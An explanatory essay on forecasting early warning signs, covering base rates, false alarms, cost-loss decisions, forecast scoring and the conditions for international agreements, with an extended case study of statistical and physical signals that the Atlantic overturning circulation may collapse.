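# Forecasting early warning signs of unsafe development, and how forecasts inform international agreements

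## What an early warning is, and how to judge one

An early warning is information that a harmful event has become more likely, delivered while someone can still do something about it. Forecasters issue such warnings about storms, epidemics, reactors and ocean currents, and more recently about the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The work is partly technical, because forecasters have to detect signs of danger in noisy measurements. It is also political, because a warning about a danger that crosses borders does little unless several states agree to act on it, usually before anyone can prove that the danger is real. In July 2026 the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* called this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make consequential decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may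 be too late to make those decisions.

Both waiting and acting on a false alarm can cause harm. Weather forecasters have argued over how to balance these risks since at least the 1880s, and most of the tools they built also apply to reactors, viruses and AI.

### Forecasts, predictions and warnings

A forecast is a statement, made before the outcome is known, about what will happen or how likely it is. A trajectory is the path a system will follow if present trends and policies continue, so a forecast of a trajectory is conditional, and people can make it wrong by changing what they do. An early warning signal is a measurable change that gives forecasters reason to raise their estimate of how likely a later harmful event is. A threshold is a stated level of a measured quantity. Some thresholds are physical, such as the temperature at which reactor fuel melts, and others are policy choices,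 such as a speed limit. A threshold becomes a trigger when an agreement ties it to an action the parties chose in advance.

Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the event, and how much is enough depends on the response. Earthquake alerts go out after the ground has begun to move and give people seconds to tens of seconds, which is enough to take cover, but a treaty can take years. Published lead times can also make forecasts look a little better than they are. The US National Weather Service, in its *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics*, averages lead times only over the events that forecasters caught, so a system that misses half its storms can still have a long average lead time.

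Predicting an event is much harder than detecting that its risk has risen. The United States Geological Survey (USGS), in *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*, requires a prediction to give the date and time, the place and the magnitude. By that standard, nobody has predicted a major earthquake. Seismologists can say that about 5% of earthquakes precede a larger one nearby within a week. Every earthquake is therefore a weak early warning signal, since about 95% are not followed by a larger one. Several decades ago, a forecast in China based on small tremors and odd animal behaviour persuaded many people to sleep outdoors, which saved them when the main shock came. The USGS adds that such tremors rarely precede a large earthquake, and that the next large one in China had no precursors and killed thousands.

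### What a warning does to the odds

A yes-or-no warning system has four possible outcomes: a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct all-clear. *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, illustrates this with an invented year of rain forecasts. Rain fell on 105 days, and the forecasts predicted it on 82 of them, a detection rate of 78%. They also predicted rain on 38 of the 260 dry days, a false alarm rate of 15%. But of the 120 days with rain forecast, 38 stayed dry, so 32% of the warnings were false. Meteorologists call this last figure the false alarm *ratio*. The two terms are easy to confuse, but when an event is rare, the false alarm rate can be low even though most warnings are false.

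They come apart because of the base rate, which is how often the event happens in comparable situations before anyone considers a signal. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(danger given warning) = P(warning given danger) × P(danger) ÷ P(warning)

Suppose that 5% of situations of some kind end in disaster, that a signal appears in 90% of those, and that it also appears in 20% of the harmless ones. In a thousand situations the counts come out like this:

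| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

Of the 235 warnings, 45 are true, or about 19%, so roughly four in five warnings are false even though the signal catches nine disasters in ten. The signal is still useful, because a warning nearly quadruples the probability of disaster from its starting point of 5%, and the absence of a warning lowers it to about 0.7%.

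The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the signal, the odds of danger are 1 to 19. The signal is 4.5 times as common in dangerous cases as in harmless ones (90% against 20%), so the odds afterwards are 4.5 to 19. If a second, equally good signal were independent of the first, it would multiply the odds by 4.5 again and bring the probability to just over 50%. However, two indicators computed from the same set of measurements are rarely independent.

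Rare events also make it easy to look accurate. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley forecast tornadoes for regions of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. *Rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) reproduces his record. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 100 predicted a tornado, and 28 of those were correct. Another 23 tornadoes occurred without a warning. Finley claimed to be right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out the same year that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Neither percentage shows the value of Finley's warnings. A tornado was about fifteen times more likely after one of them (28%) than overall (1.8%).

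The base rate can also make most of a good detector's alarms false when the number of cases grows. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) derives this for searches in which the number of real targets stays fixed while the monitored population grows. Suppose there are ten real dangers, and a detector catches all of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless cases. Among 1,000 cases it raises about eleven alarms, ten of them true. Among a million it raises about 1,010, with the same ten true.

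All of this assumes that someone knows the detection and false alarm rates. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows what goes wrong when people estimate these rates by checking whether the signal came before past disasters. The fallacy is named after trials in which the prosecution shows that an innocent person would be very unlikely to match the evidence, and the court concludes that the accused is very unlikely to be innocent, even though several innocent people in a city of millions may match.

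Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population whose birth and death rates followed fixed rules, so nothing was pushing it towards a tipping point, the level of pressure beyond which a system's own feedbacks shift it to another state. Even so, 266 of 1,000 runs collapsed by chance. Before these collapses, two popular warning signals tended to rise: variance, which is how widely the numbers swing, and autocorrelation, which is how closely each reading resembles the one before. They rose because a population that collapses by chance does so through a run of declines, which looks like a trend. Anyone who studied only the collapses would have wrongly counted the rising signals as successful detections of an approaching tipping point. Avoiding this error requires also studying the cases that did not collapse. Laboratories can do that by running many copies of the same experiment, but researchers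 studying the Atlantic Ocean have only one ocean to observe.

### Acting on a warning that is probably false

Whether to act on a 19% chance of disaster depends on the stakes, even though the disaster probably will not happen. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, set out the rule that meteorologists use. Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss it would avoid, and p the probability of the event. Taking the precaution costs C whether or not the event happens, while doing nothing leads to an average loss of pL, so the precaution is worth taking when p is greater than C/L.

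If evacuating a city costs a tenth of what an unprepared city would lose in a hurricane, the governor should order an evacuation whenever the probability of a hurricane exceeds 10%. At 19%, evacuating is the right decision, even though about four in five such evacuations will turn out to have been unnecessary. If an evacuation costs 1 unit (C) and a hurricane costs an unprepared city 10 units (L), acting on a hundred such warnings costs 100 units, while ignoring them costs 190, because about 19 of the hurricanes will hit.

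The rule also shows who can use a given warning. With the signal in the table above, the probability is 19% after a warning and 0.7% without one, so the signal changes decisions only for people whose ratio of cost to loss is between those two values. People with a higher ratio will never act, and people with a lower one should take the precaution permanently. Differences in this ratio are one reason why two governments can receive the same forecast, believe it equally, and do different things.

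Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, grants that the model has "obvious limitations". The most serious one here is that it assumes the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the loss avoided is L/2, the probability needed to justify acting doubles from 10% to 20%, and the 19% warning is no longer enough. A state that acts alone against a shared danger is often in this position, because it bears the whole cost of its restraint but avoids only the part of the loss that its own conduct would have caused. An agreement that binds the other states raises the loss avoided and so lowers the probability needed to justify acting. The rule also requires an estimate of L, and for some disasters nobody has a credible one.

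Warnings are also useful only if people keep responding to them. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the same arithmetic to the fable. Responding to an alarm costs the village 60 dollars, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth 10 dollars. The three sheep at risk are worth 200 dollars each, or 600 dollars in total. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the probability of a wolf is above 10%, and up to 90% of his alarms could be false even if he judged correctly each time, but the villagers stopped responding after two or three.

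Roulston and Smith then modelled an audience whose willingness to respond rises with the probability at which warnings are issued. When acting costs little and forecasts of every probability are equally common, the best threshold for issuing a warning is about 58%, far above the ratio of cost to loss. The British weather service was then using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. But the result depends on how quickly people lose patience, which Roulston and Smith describe as poorly understood. When confident forecasts are rare and the audience is very impatient, raising the threshold saves less than 5%. They prefer that forecasters publish the probability and let each user choose a threshold.

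### Misses against false alarms

Most signals are continuous, so somebody has to choose the level that counts as a warning. A lower level catches more disasters but raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a tool from signal processing, shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible level. A useless signal gives a straight diagonal line because the two rates are always equal. If it detects 30% of disasters, it also gives a warning in 30% of harmless cases. A good signal's curve bends towards the corner where every disaster is detected and there are no false alarms.

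The signal in the worked example, with 90% detection and 20% false alarms, is one point on such a curve. Suppose a stricter setting on the same instrument gives 60% detection and 5% false alarms. In a thousand situations, the strict setting raises about 78 warnings, of which 39% are true, while the looser original raises 235, of which 19% are true. The strict setting also misses 20 disasters instead of 5. If the precaution taken after each warning does 1 unit of harm and each missed disaster does 50, the total harm is 485 with the loose setting and about 1,078 with the strict one. If a missed disaster does only 3 units of harm, the totals are 250 and about 138. Choosing the right point on the curve therefore requires knowing how much harm each kind of error does. For catastrophes, the calculation usually favours accepting many false alarms.

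Few people who propose early warning signals publish the curve. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, calculated it for three data sets: a simulated population under growing stress, water fleas that experimenters were driving towards collapse in a laboratory tank, and an Antarctic ice-core record of the approach to a glaciation. They compared rising variance with a more demanding method, which fits one equation for a stable system and another for a system approaching a tipping point, then measures which fits the data better.

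| Data | Detected at 5% false alarms: variance | Detected at 5% false alarms: fitted equations | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | False alarms at 90% detection: fitted equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, variance did about as well as chance. The fitted equations did better nearly everywhere, but on the simulated population, variance gave slightly fewer false alarms when set to catch 90% of collapses. The fitted equations' perfect score on the ice core is also somewhat suspect. Boettiger and Hastings estimated these rates by generating 500 artificial records from each fitted equation, so the rates hold only if the equations are right. They call this a "best-case scenario".

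Outside that best case, some collapses give no signal at any setting. A sudden outside shock or chance can tip a stable system, and pressure can build too fast for a trend to show. Many of these methods look for critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. This requires the system to approach its tipping point gradually.

### Calibration and the Brier score

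An examiner can judge a forecaster who gives probabilities by checking calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events the forecaster gave a 20% chance, about a fifth should occur. A single outcome can't prove the forecaster wrong, because an event with a 20% chance will sometimes happen.

Forecasts need to be calibrated, but calibration is rather easy to fake. If twenty of a hundred events happen, a forecaster who gives every event 20% is perfectly calibrated. So is a forecaster who gives 50% to forty events, of which twenty happen, and 0% to the other sixty, of which none do. Only the second forecaster distinguishes more likely events from less likely ones, and the Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0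 if it did not, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.16 and the second 0.10.

The score is misleading when events are rare. If one case in a thousand ends in disaster, a forecaster who always answers "zero" scores 0.001, which looks excellent. *Forecast verification* warns of this and recommends comparing forecasts with a reference forecast, usually the base rate, against which the forecaster who always answers "zero" shows no skill.

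According to Palmer and Richardson, the comparison matters because the resulting skill score equals the economic value of the forecasts, averaged over users with every ratio of cost to loss from 0 to 1. This averaging is a weakness when the loss would be catastrophic. If a disaster would be fifty times as costly as the precaution against it, the ratio is 2%, and users at or below that ratio make up only a fiftieth of the range, so a forecaster can score well overall while serving them badly.

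Small probabilities are hard to check. Suppose an expert gives each of a hundred separate dangers a 1% chance, when the true chance of each is 2%. There is a 13% chance that none of them happens, in which case the expert looks, if anything, too pessimistic. If a danger can occur only once, there is no series of outcomes to check, and the best available evidence is the forecaster's record on other questions.

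### When past averages mislead

The arithmetic so far treats the loss as a known number. But for some hazards, most of the harm comes from a few enormous events, so the average of past losses is a poor guide to the next one. For example, a hazard might have a 1% chance each year of causing a loss of 1,000, and otherwise cause a loss of 1. Its long-run average is about 11 a year. But a fifty-year record has about a 60% chance of containing no bad year, and an analyst with that record will report an average of 1.

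Statisticians say that such losses have heavy, or fat, tails. They usually measure this with an exponent, α. For large losses, the chance of exceeding a size x shrinks roughly in proportion to x to the power of minus α, so a smaller α means that extreme losses are more common. When α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, and the sample average does not converge, however many observations are added. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, put deaths from pandemics in this class. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the true average must be finite, but it is still hard to estimate from a few centuries of plagues. Taleb and his colleagues calculate that even with α at about 1.13, it would take 10^14 observations to make an average as reliable as one from 30 observations of a well-behaved quantity. *Forecasting* (2020),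 a broad survey of the field, takes the same view of pandemics and wars, but relies on Taleb's work for it.

When a harm grows exponentially, uncertainty about its growth rate raises the expected harm. An outbreak that grows 10% a day multiplies about 300-fold in sixty days. If the rate is equally likely to be 8% or 12%, the outbreak multiplies about 100-fold or 900-fold, which averages to 500-fold. The average growth rate is still 10%, but the expected harm is more than 50% higher. Taleb and colleagues conclude that poor data can be a reason to act sooner, and they call it a fallacy to put off a decision merely because more will be known later. They limit the argument to harms that multiply and threaten a whole system. Their model of good practice is the Netherlands, which builds its dykes for extreme seas, including some worse than any on record, rather than for average ones.

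This has led to a dispute with researchers who run forecasting tournaments, in which people assign probabilities to yes-or-no questions and the organisers score their forecasts. Taleb and colleagues accept that the Brier score suits such questions but deny that the answers help with managing risk. Philip Tetlock, the best known of the tournament researchers, and colleagues criticised the argument in 2022 and asked for the track record of a programme that hedges against extreme events. *The Probability Conflation* (2023) replies that no single track record could settle a mathematical point about yes-or-no forecasts of events like Covid-19.

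Under the cost-loss rule, each camp seems to have half of what a decision needs. Suppose a tournament establishes that a disaster has a 1% chance and the precaution costs 10. If the loss would be 100, the precaution is worth taking only when the chance is above 10%, so a 1% chance doesn't justify it. If the loss would be 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the same 1% chance is more than enough. A good probability is therefore not enough to settle the decision, and neither is a theory of tails without a probability.

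Taleb and colleagues also point out that a forecast may prevent the disaster it predicts by frightening people into acting. This complicates every record of warnings, because when no disaster follows a warning, an examiner cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the alarm was false or it worked.

### From a warning to an agreement

A warning can pass all these tests and still not lead to an international agreement. Analysts of AI governance have studied past cases, mainly the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19, and proposed five conditions that make an agreement more likely.

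1. An institution already exists with the expertise and the standing to bring governments together, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did when Chernobyl exploded in 1986.
2. The cause is clear. Fallout led back to one Soviet reactor, whereas the origin of Covid-19 is still in dispute.
3. The harm crosses borders. The damage at Three Mile Island in 1979 stayed in the United States, and no treaty followed.
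4. Political interests line up, at least for a while.
5. A solution is at hand, such as the substitutes that chemical companies had developed for the gases that destroy ozone.

This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is thin. The analysts chose cases that were well documented and already familiar in debates about AI, a kind of selection that Boettiger and Hastings warn about. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so a handful of cases cannot show which conditions matter. The conditions also overlap, since states tend to build institutions where their interests already agree. Hindsight is another problem, because it is easier to find "political alignment" in a case when one knows it ended in a treaty. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had an obvious source, and the same agency was already in place, yet the accident produced only a non-binding action plan, so those two conditions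 are not sufficient. A disaster is not necessary either, since states negotiated the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties without one. A fair test would judge the conditions in each case before looking at how it ended, and would include the warnings that few people remember because they led to no agreement.

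## Statistical signs that the Atlantic overturning circulation may collapse

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north through the Atlantic. In the far north the water cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and flows back south at depth. The heat it releases keeps winters in north-western Europe mild. Climate scientists expect global warming to weaken the circulation, and some fear that it could pass a tipping point and shut down. Instruments have measured the flow continuously only since 2004, so forecasters have searched older temperature records for indirect signs that the circulation is approaching collapse.

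### Why the circulation might have two stable states

The fear of a collapse comes from a feedback involving salt. Salty water is denser than fresh water, so the current helps keep itself going by bringing salt to the places where water sinks. If rain or melting ice dilutes the surface there, less water sinks, the current slows and brings less salt, and the surface becomes even fresher.

In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel reduced this to a model with two boxes of water, one warm and one cold. In a simplified version, the temperature difference between the boxes drives a flow of strength 1, and the salinity difference s holds it back, so the actual flow q is 1 − s. The current removes fresh water from the north at a rate of q × s. In a steady state, this must equal the rate F at which rain and meltwater add it:

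F = q(1 − q)

If F is 0.16, the flow in the model can be 0.8, 0.2, or about 0.14 in the reverse direction. At 0.8 the current is stable, because a little extra fresh water slows it only slightly and makes the water it carries away fresher, so the surplus drains. At 0.2 the current is unstable, because it is already so weak that any further slowing reduces the amount of fresh water it carries away, and the surplus grows. The weak reverse flow is also stable, so the circulation can be either strong or collapsed with the same amount of rain and meltwater.

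As F rises, the two forward flows converge, and they meet at a flow of 0.5 when F reaches 0.25. Above that level of F, only the collapsed state remains. A current at just over half of its maximum strength can therefore be close to collapse. Lowering F to 0.16 afterwards would not restore the current, because the collapsed state persists until F falls to zero. The model leaves out winds and eddies and reduces the ocean to two boxes, and oceanographers disagree about whether the real ocean behaves this way.

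### Critical slowing down

In Stommel's model, small disturbances to the strong current die away at a rate of √(1 − 4F). The rate is 0.6 when F is 0.16, 0.2 when F is 0.24, and zero at the tipping point. This decline in the rate is called critical slowing down, and it suggests a way to measure the distance to a tipping point without knowing where the tipping point is.

Nobody can push the Atlantic and time its recovery, but the weather pushes it constantly. The simplest description of a system under such random disturbances is

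dx = −λx dt + σ dB

Here x is the distance from the normal state, λ is the recovery rate, σ is the strength of the disturbances, and dB is random noise. After a time Δt, a fraction exp(−λΔt) of any deviation is left. The new disturbances have nothing to do with the old ones, so this fraction is also the correlation between successive readings:

correlation = exp(−λΔt)

The variance follows from a balance. Over a short time δ, recovery shrinks each deviation by a fraction λδ and so shrinks the variance V by 2λVδ, while the disturbances add σ²δ. The two are equal when

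V = σ²/(2λ)

If λ falls from 1 to 0.25 per year, the variance quadruples, from 0.5σ² to 2σ², and the correlation between readings a year apart rises from 0.37 to 0.78. A forecaster who sees both increase has some reason to think the system is losing stability.

The variance and the correlation can also mislead, because both can rise while the system remains equally stable. If rougher weather doubles σ, the variance quadruples. The correlation does not depend on σ, but it rises if the disturbances become more persistent, for example because mild winters start to come in runs.

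Both measures also need a lot of data. With a record of T years, the estimated variance is typically off by a fraction √(2/(λT)) of the true variance. For fifty years of data, that is 20% when λ is 1 and 40% when λ is 0.25. The error is larger for a slower system because it gives fewer independent readings in the same time. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found the signals in a full climate model in which they had forced the circulation to collapse. The signals gave up to 250 years' warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

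### How two researchers dated the collapse

The best-known forecast comes from Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*. As a proxy for the missing flow data, they used sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in the subpolar gyre, a rotating system of currents south of Greenland and Iceland. The AMOC brings heat to this region, so a weaker flow should leave it cooler than the rest of the warming ocean. They removed the seasonal cycle and subtracted twice the average warming of the world's oceans, because that multiple gave the best match to a separate estimate of the flow between 1957 and 2004.

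Next they calculated the variance and the correlation in a moving 50-year window. Both rose above their natural range around 1970 and stayed there.

To turn this into a date, they needed a model of how the approach to a tipping point unfolds. They used the standard equation for a fold, the type of tipping point in Stommel's model, where a stable state and an unstable one meet and vanish:

dX = −[A(X − m)² + c] dt + σ dB

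The quantity c is the pressure on the system. It starts negative, and the system tips when it reaches zero. The recovery rate is 2√(A|c|), where A is a constant, so its square is proportional to how much the pressure must still rise before the system tips. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed that the pressure was constant until some year and then rose linearly. The squared recovery rate, which they could estimate from the data, should then fall linearly, and the forecast is the year in which it reaches zero. In the best fit, the pressure starts rising in 1924 and reaches zero 133 years later, in 2057.

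A second method fitted the whole equation at once by finding the values that make the observed record most probable. It also gave 2057 at first, with a 95% interval from 2025 to 2095. Those figures are out of date, though many people still quote them. In an August *Author Correction*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2025) reported an error in their code. The second method now gives 2065, with an interval from 2037 to 2109. An earlier preprint gave an interval from 2034 to 2128.

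They obtained the interval by simulating 1,000 records from the fitted equation and estimating the date again from each. It therefore shows how far chance alone would move the answer if the equation were right, and it leaves out the possibility that the equation is wrong. The proxy matters at least as much, as their own check shows:

| Global ocean warming subtracted from the proxy | Estimated tipping year | 95% interval |
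|---|---|---|
| Once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Twice (their choice) | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Three times | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

Earlier researchers had subtracted the warming once. Going back to their version delays the collapse by 58 years.

The paper also shows that, with the fitted values, variance is a usable warning signal only from roughly 60 to roughly 20 years before the tipping date. Before that period, the rise in variance is too small to detect with 50 years of data, and after it, a random disturbance is likely to tip the system before the pressure does.

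### Why critics reject the date

In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) first tested two prediction methods on a system that cannot tip. They generated 10,000 records from a linear model with a drifting average and increasingly persistent noise. The method of Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave a tipping date for every record. A simpler method, which extrapolates the rising correlation, gave one for about three-quarters of them. Both methods assume that the system can tip, which makes them prone to false alarms when it can't.

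Assuming a straight line is another weak point. Carbon dioxide's heating effect has grown roughly in a straight line since 1850, but only the most extreme of the standard emissions scenarios continues that line, and it assumes a fast-growing fossil-fuel economy and no climate policy. Air pollution probably also masked some of the circulation's weakening in recent decades, and a straight line can't represent that effect.

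The temperature record is a much larger source of uncertainty than the eight-year coding error. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, and the dataset that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used fills the gaps with smoothed estimates. Smoothing lowers the variance of the early decades, so the variance appears to rise as real measurements replace the estimates. When Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same method to other datasets, the estimated collapse date moved from this century to after the year 3000. When they also used other proxies, it moved beyond 4700. Carrying all the uncertainty in the data through to the forecast gave a range from 2050 to infinity.

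The critics accept part of the evidence. Gaps in the data affect the correlation and the recovery rate less than they affect the variance, and Ben-Yami and colleagues report that signs of slowing down remain significant across datasets and proxies. They take this to mean that the system is less stable than it used to be, which is a much weaker claim than predicting the date of a collapse. The subpolar gyre may also have its own tipping point, in which case the temperatures could be a warning about the gyre rather than the whole circulation.

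To find out where the signal comes from, Niklas Boers, one of those critics, later looked for it in 27 climate models' simulations of the years 1850 to 2014 (*No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation in historical CMIP6 simulations*, 2026). The temperature proxy shows critical slowing down in the observations but in none of the models. Boers concludes that the circulation in the models is not losing stability. He also argues that no other process in the models can produce the signal, so the critical slowing down in the observations probably reflects a real change in the AMOC.

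The second conclusion depends on the models' accuracy. If they leave out or misrepresent some process that makes North Atlantic temperatures more persistent, the comparison can't rule that process out. Simulated records also have no gaps, so they can't reproduce a signal that comes from how people filled gaps in the real records. Still, the result makes the models less reassuring, because they fail to reproduce the feature in question.

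### Indicators based on physics

Another approach is to measure the salt feedback directly. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2023), in *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, added fresh water to the North Atlantic in a full climate model, slowly enough that any sudden change would come from the feedback rather than the added water. The current weakened gradually for 1,750 simulated years. Over the next hundred, it fell from about 10 million to 2 million cubic metres per second, and temperatures in several European cities dropped by 5 to 15°C.

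The indicator is the amount of fresh water that the overturning carries across 34° south, level with the southern tip of Africa. When the figure is negative, the current removes fresh water from the Atlantic, so a weaker current leaves more behind, which weakens it further and pushes it towards collapse. In the simulation, the figure fell for centuries as the current exported more and more of the added water. It reached its minimum just before the collapse, when the current became too weak to export the water as fast as it was added.

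Estimates for the real ocean that combine measurements with models put the figure below zero and show it falling over the past 40 years. Van Westen and colleagues conclude from this that the AMOC is on course to tip, but they can't say how far away the tipping point is. In the simulation they could estimate the minimum almost 100 years ahead, but a century of data was too little for a reliable estimate, and records of the real ocean are no longer than that.

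They also tested the statistical signals on the same simulated collapse. Neither variance nor correlation rose consistently beforehand. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's method gave an accurate tipping date when applied to one 130-year stretch of the simulation, but not when applied to most 150-year stretches. The real record is a single 150-year stretch, and nobody knows whether it is one that would give an accurate date.

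The physical indicator has a clearer mechanism, but it comes from a single run of one model. To make the circulation collapse, van Westen and colleagues had to add fresh water about 80 times as fast as Greenland's ice is now melting. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) have since proposed a sign that would be easier to see. In a detailed ocean simulation, the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites have recorded a northward trend in the Gulf Stream's path since 1993.

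### Tests that include oceans that did not collapse

Looking for signals only in simulations that end in collapse can lead to the selection error that Boettiger and Hastings identified. This error is hard to avoid when studying the Atlantic circulation, because running a full climate model thousands of times takes too much computing time.

In *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a five-box model, much simpler than the full climate model it was tuned to match. They ran it many times with the same increase in fresh water but different random disturbances, so that some runs collapsed and others did not. They then took 50,000 records of each kind and tested whether the usual warning signals, variance and autocorrelation, could distinguish them 200 years before the collapse. Judged by receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, both signals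 did no better than guessing. The strength of the current itself was hardly more useful, because it was similar in both groups until shortly before the collapse.

Zhang and colleagues did better with a neural network trained on 200-year stretches of the records, which detected subtler differences in the shape of the fluctuations. About 100 years before the circulation collapsed, the network's estimated probability of collapse had risen clearly above the range for runs without a collapse. The network was less accurate when fresh water increased quickly, which is probably the more relevant case.

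This result is hard to apply to the Atlantic for two reasons. The network learned from tens of thousands of collapses in a five-box ocean model, and there is no collapse in the real ocean to check it against. Half of the test records also ended in collapse. If the true base rate is much lower, a much larger share of the network's warnings will be false, as with any detector.

The standard signals can be weak outside oceans too, since rising variance did no better than chance on Boettiger and Hastings' water fleas.

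### Collapses without slowing down

Critical slowing down appears when pressure builds slowly towards a fold. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) notes that a system can also leave its stable state because of a random disturbance while the pressure stays the same, or because the pressure changes without reaching the tipping point. In both cases the recovery rate may give no useful warning.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the current collapsed when freshwater input reached 0.53 million cubic metres per second, if the input increased over 10,000 years without random disturbances. With disturbances, it collapsed at 0.43 on average. When the input increased over only 200 years and stopped at 0.39, below both levels, the current still collapsed in 21% of runs. In this model, at least, there is no single safe limit, because collapse depends on how much fresh water is added, how quickly, and chance.

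The speed of warming also affects whether the AMOC collapses in a full climate model. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) increased carbon dioxide by 0.5 parts per million a year, much more slowly than it is rising now, and the circulation survived 5.5°C of global warming. With faster increases, it collapsed at about 2°C. Slow warming gave the deep ocean time to adjust along with the surface. The usual estimate of the threshold is 4°C, with a range from 1.4 to 8°C, but this result suggests that the threshold is not a fixed temperature. Governments have written their climate goals mainly as temperatures, so an agreement meant to protect the AMOC might also have to limit how fast the world warms.

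### What the specialists agree on

In June 2026, 61 experts from 11 countries met to discuss the evidence. They broadly agreed that statistical early warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose in real-world application", according to the organisers' report, *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026), because they could raise false alarms and reveal little without a deeper understanding of the physics. The experts also agreed that the AMOC will weaken as the world warms, and that 20 years of direct measurement are too few to separate a human-caused trend from natural swings.

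The participants disagreed about nearly everything else a forecaster would want to know. Some thought the AMOC had weakened since 1850, and others did not. They disputed whether the cool patch south of Greenland reliably measures the flow, as the temperature proxy assumes. They also disputed whether realistic warming could tip the circulation at all. The base rate is uncertain too, because they judged the evidence for total collapses in the distant past to be weaker than researchers once believed. They doubted that experiments that add fresh water to a model can settle the question, since warmer air may be the more likely cause of a slowdown. That criticism applies to the physical indicator as well as the statistical ones.

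The workshop rejected the method but did not conclude that the circulation is safe. Estimates of the risk still differ widely. In its latest full report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, judged a collapse in this century very unlikely, but with only medium confidence. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that the panel had lowered its confidence since earlier reports. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf, quoted in *Atlantic current system AMOC now looks far more likely to collapse*, used to put the chance of a shutdown at about 5%. In April 2026 he said, "Now it looks like it's more than 50%." The estimates may differ partly because people are estimating different things, since the circulation could pass a point of no return in this century and shut down in the next.

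### Who acts on the evidence

In November 2025, with the risk still in dispute, Iceland designated a possible collapse a national security concern (Withers and Jacobsen, *Iceland sees security risk, existential threat in Atlantic Ocean current's possible collapse*, 2025). The designation allows the government to plan for the worst case. In September and October 2026, about a hundred experts, including the climate minister, Jóhann Páll Jóhannsson, took part in exercises that simulated a severe weakening. Jóhannsson accepts that a complete shutdown before 2100 may be unlikely, but he argues that a country used to volcanoes should treat uncertain dangers with enormous consequences as matters of security (Federalna, *Island upozorava na egzistencijalnu prijetnju zbog mogućeg kolapsa ključne atlantske struje*, 2026, a Bosnian broadcaster's summary of an interview).

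This is the cost-loss rule in practice, except that the government still cannot say what a collapse would cost the country, as Teige (2026) reports in *Iceland Puts More Money Into Ocean Monitoring*. Preparation and monitoring are cheap enough to justify without that figure. The same reasoning does not extend to preventing the collapse, because Iceland's own emissions are a tiny share of the world's. Its Climate Council nonetheless urged the minister in April to cut emissions much faster, as Thorsson (2026) reported in *Iceland's Climate Council warns AMOC collapse demands action now*. The council argued that recent research had narrowed the uncertainties, but the workshop five weeks later showed that they were still wide.

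Other governments have mostly commissioned reports and research. A Nordic report in February 2026 called for stronger emission cuts, monitoring and preparedness, according to the Arctic Centre's *Nordic report on the impacts of a AMOC tipping urges stronger mitigation* (2026). None of these steps commits another state to act if a measurement crosses a given level.

The largest attempt to build a better warning is a programme launched in 2025 by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the UK government. The programme now has £114 million, according to ARIA's *Forecasting Tipping Points*. It concentrates on the subpolar gyre, where a tipping point might be only decades away. This focus also removes one ambiguity in the temperature record, because a warning about the gyre would no longer have to be treated as a warning about the whole AMOC. Applications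 for the second phase closed on 2 December 2026.

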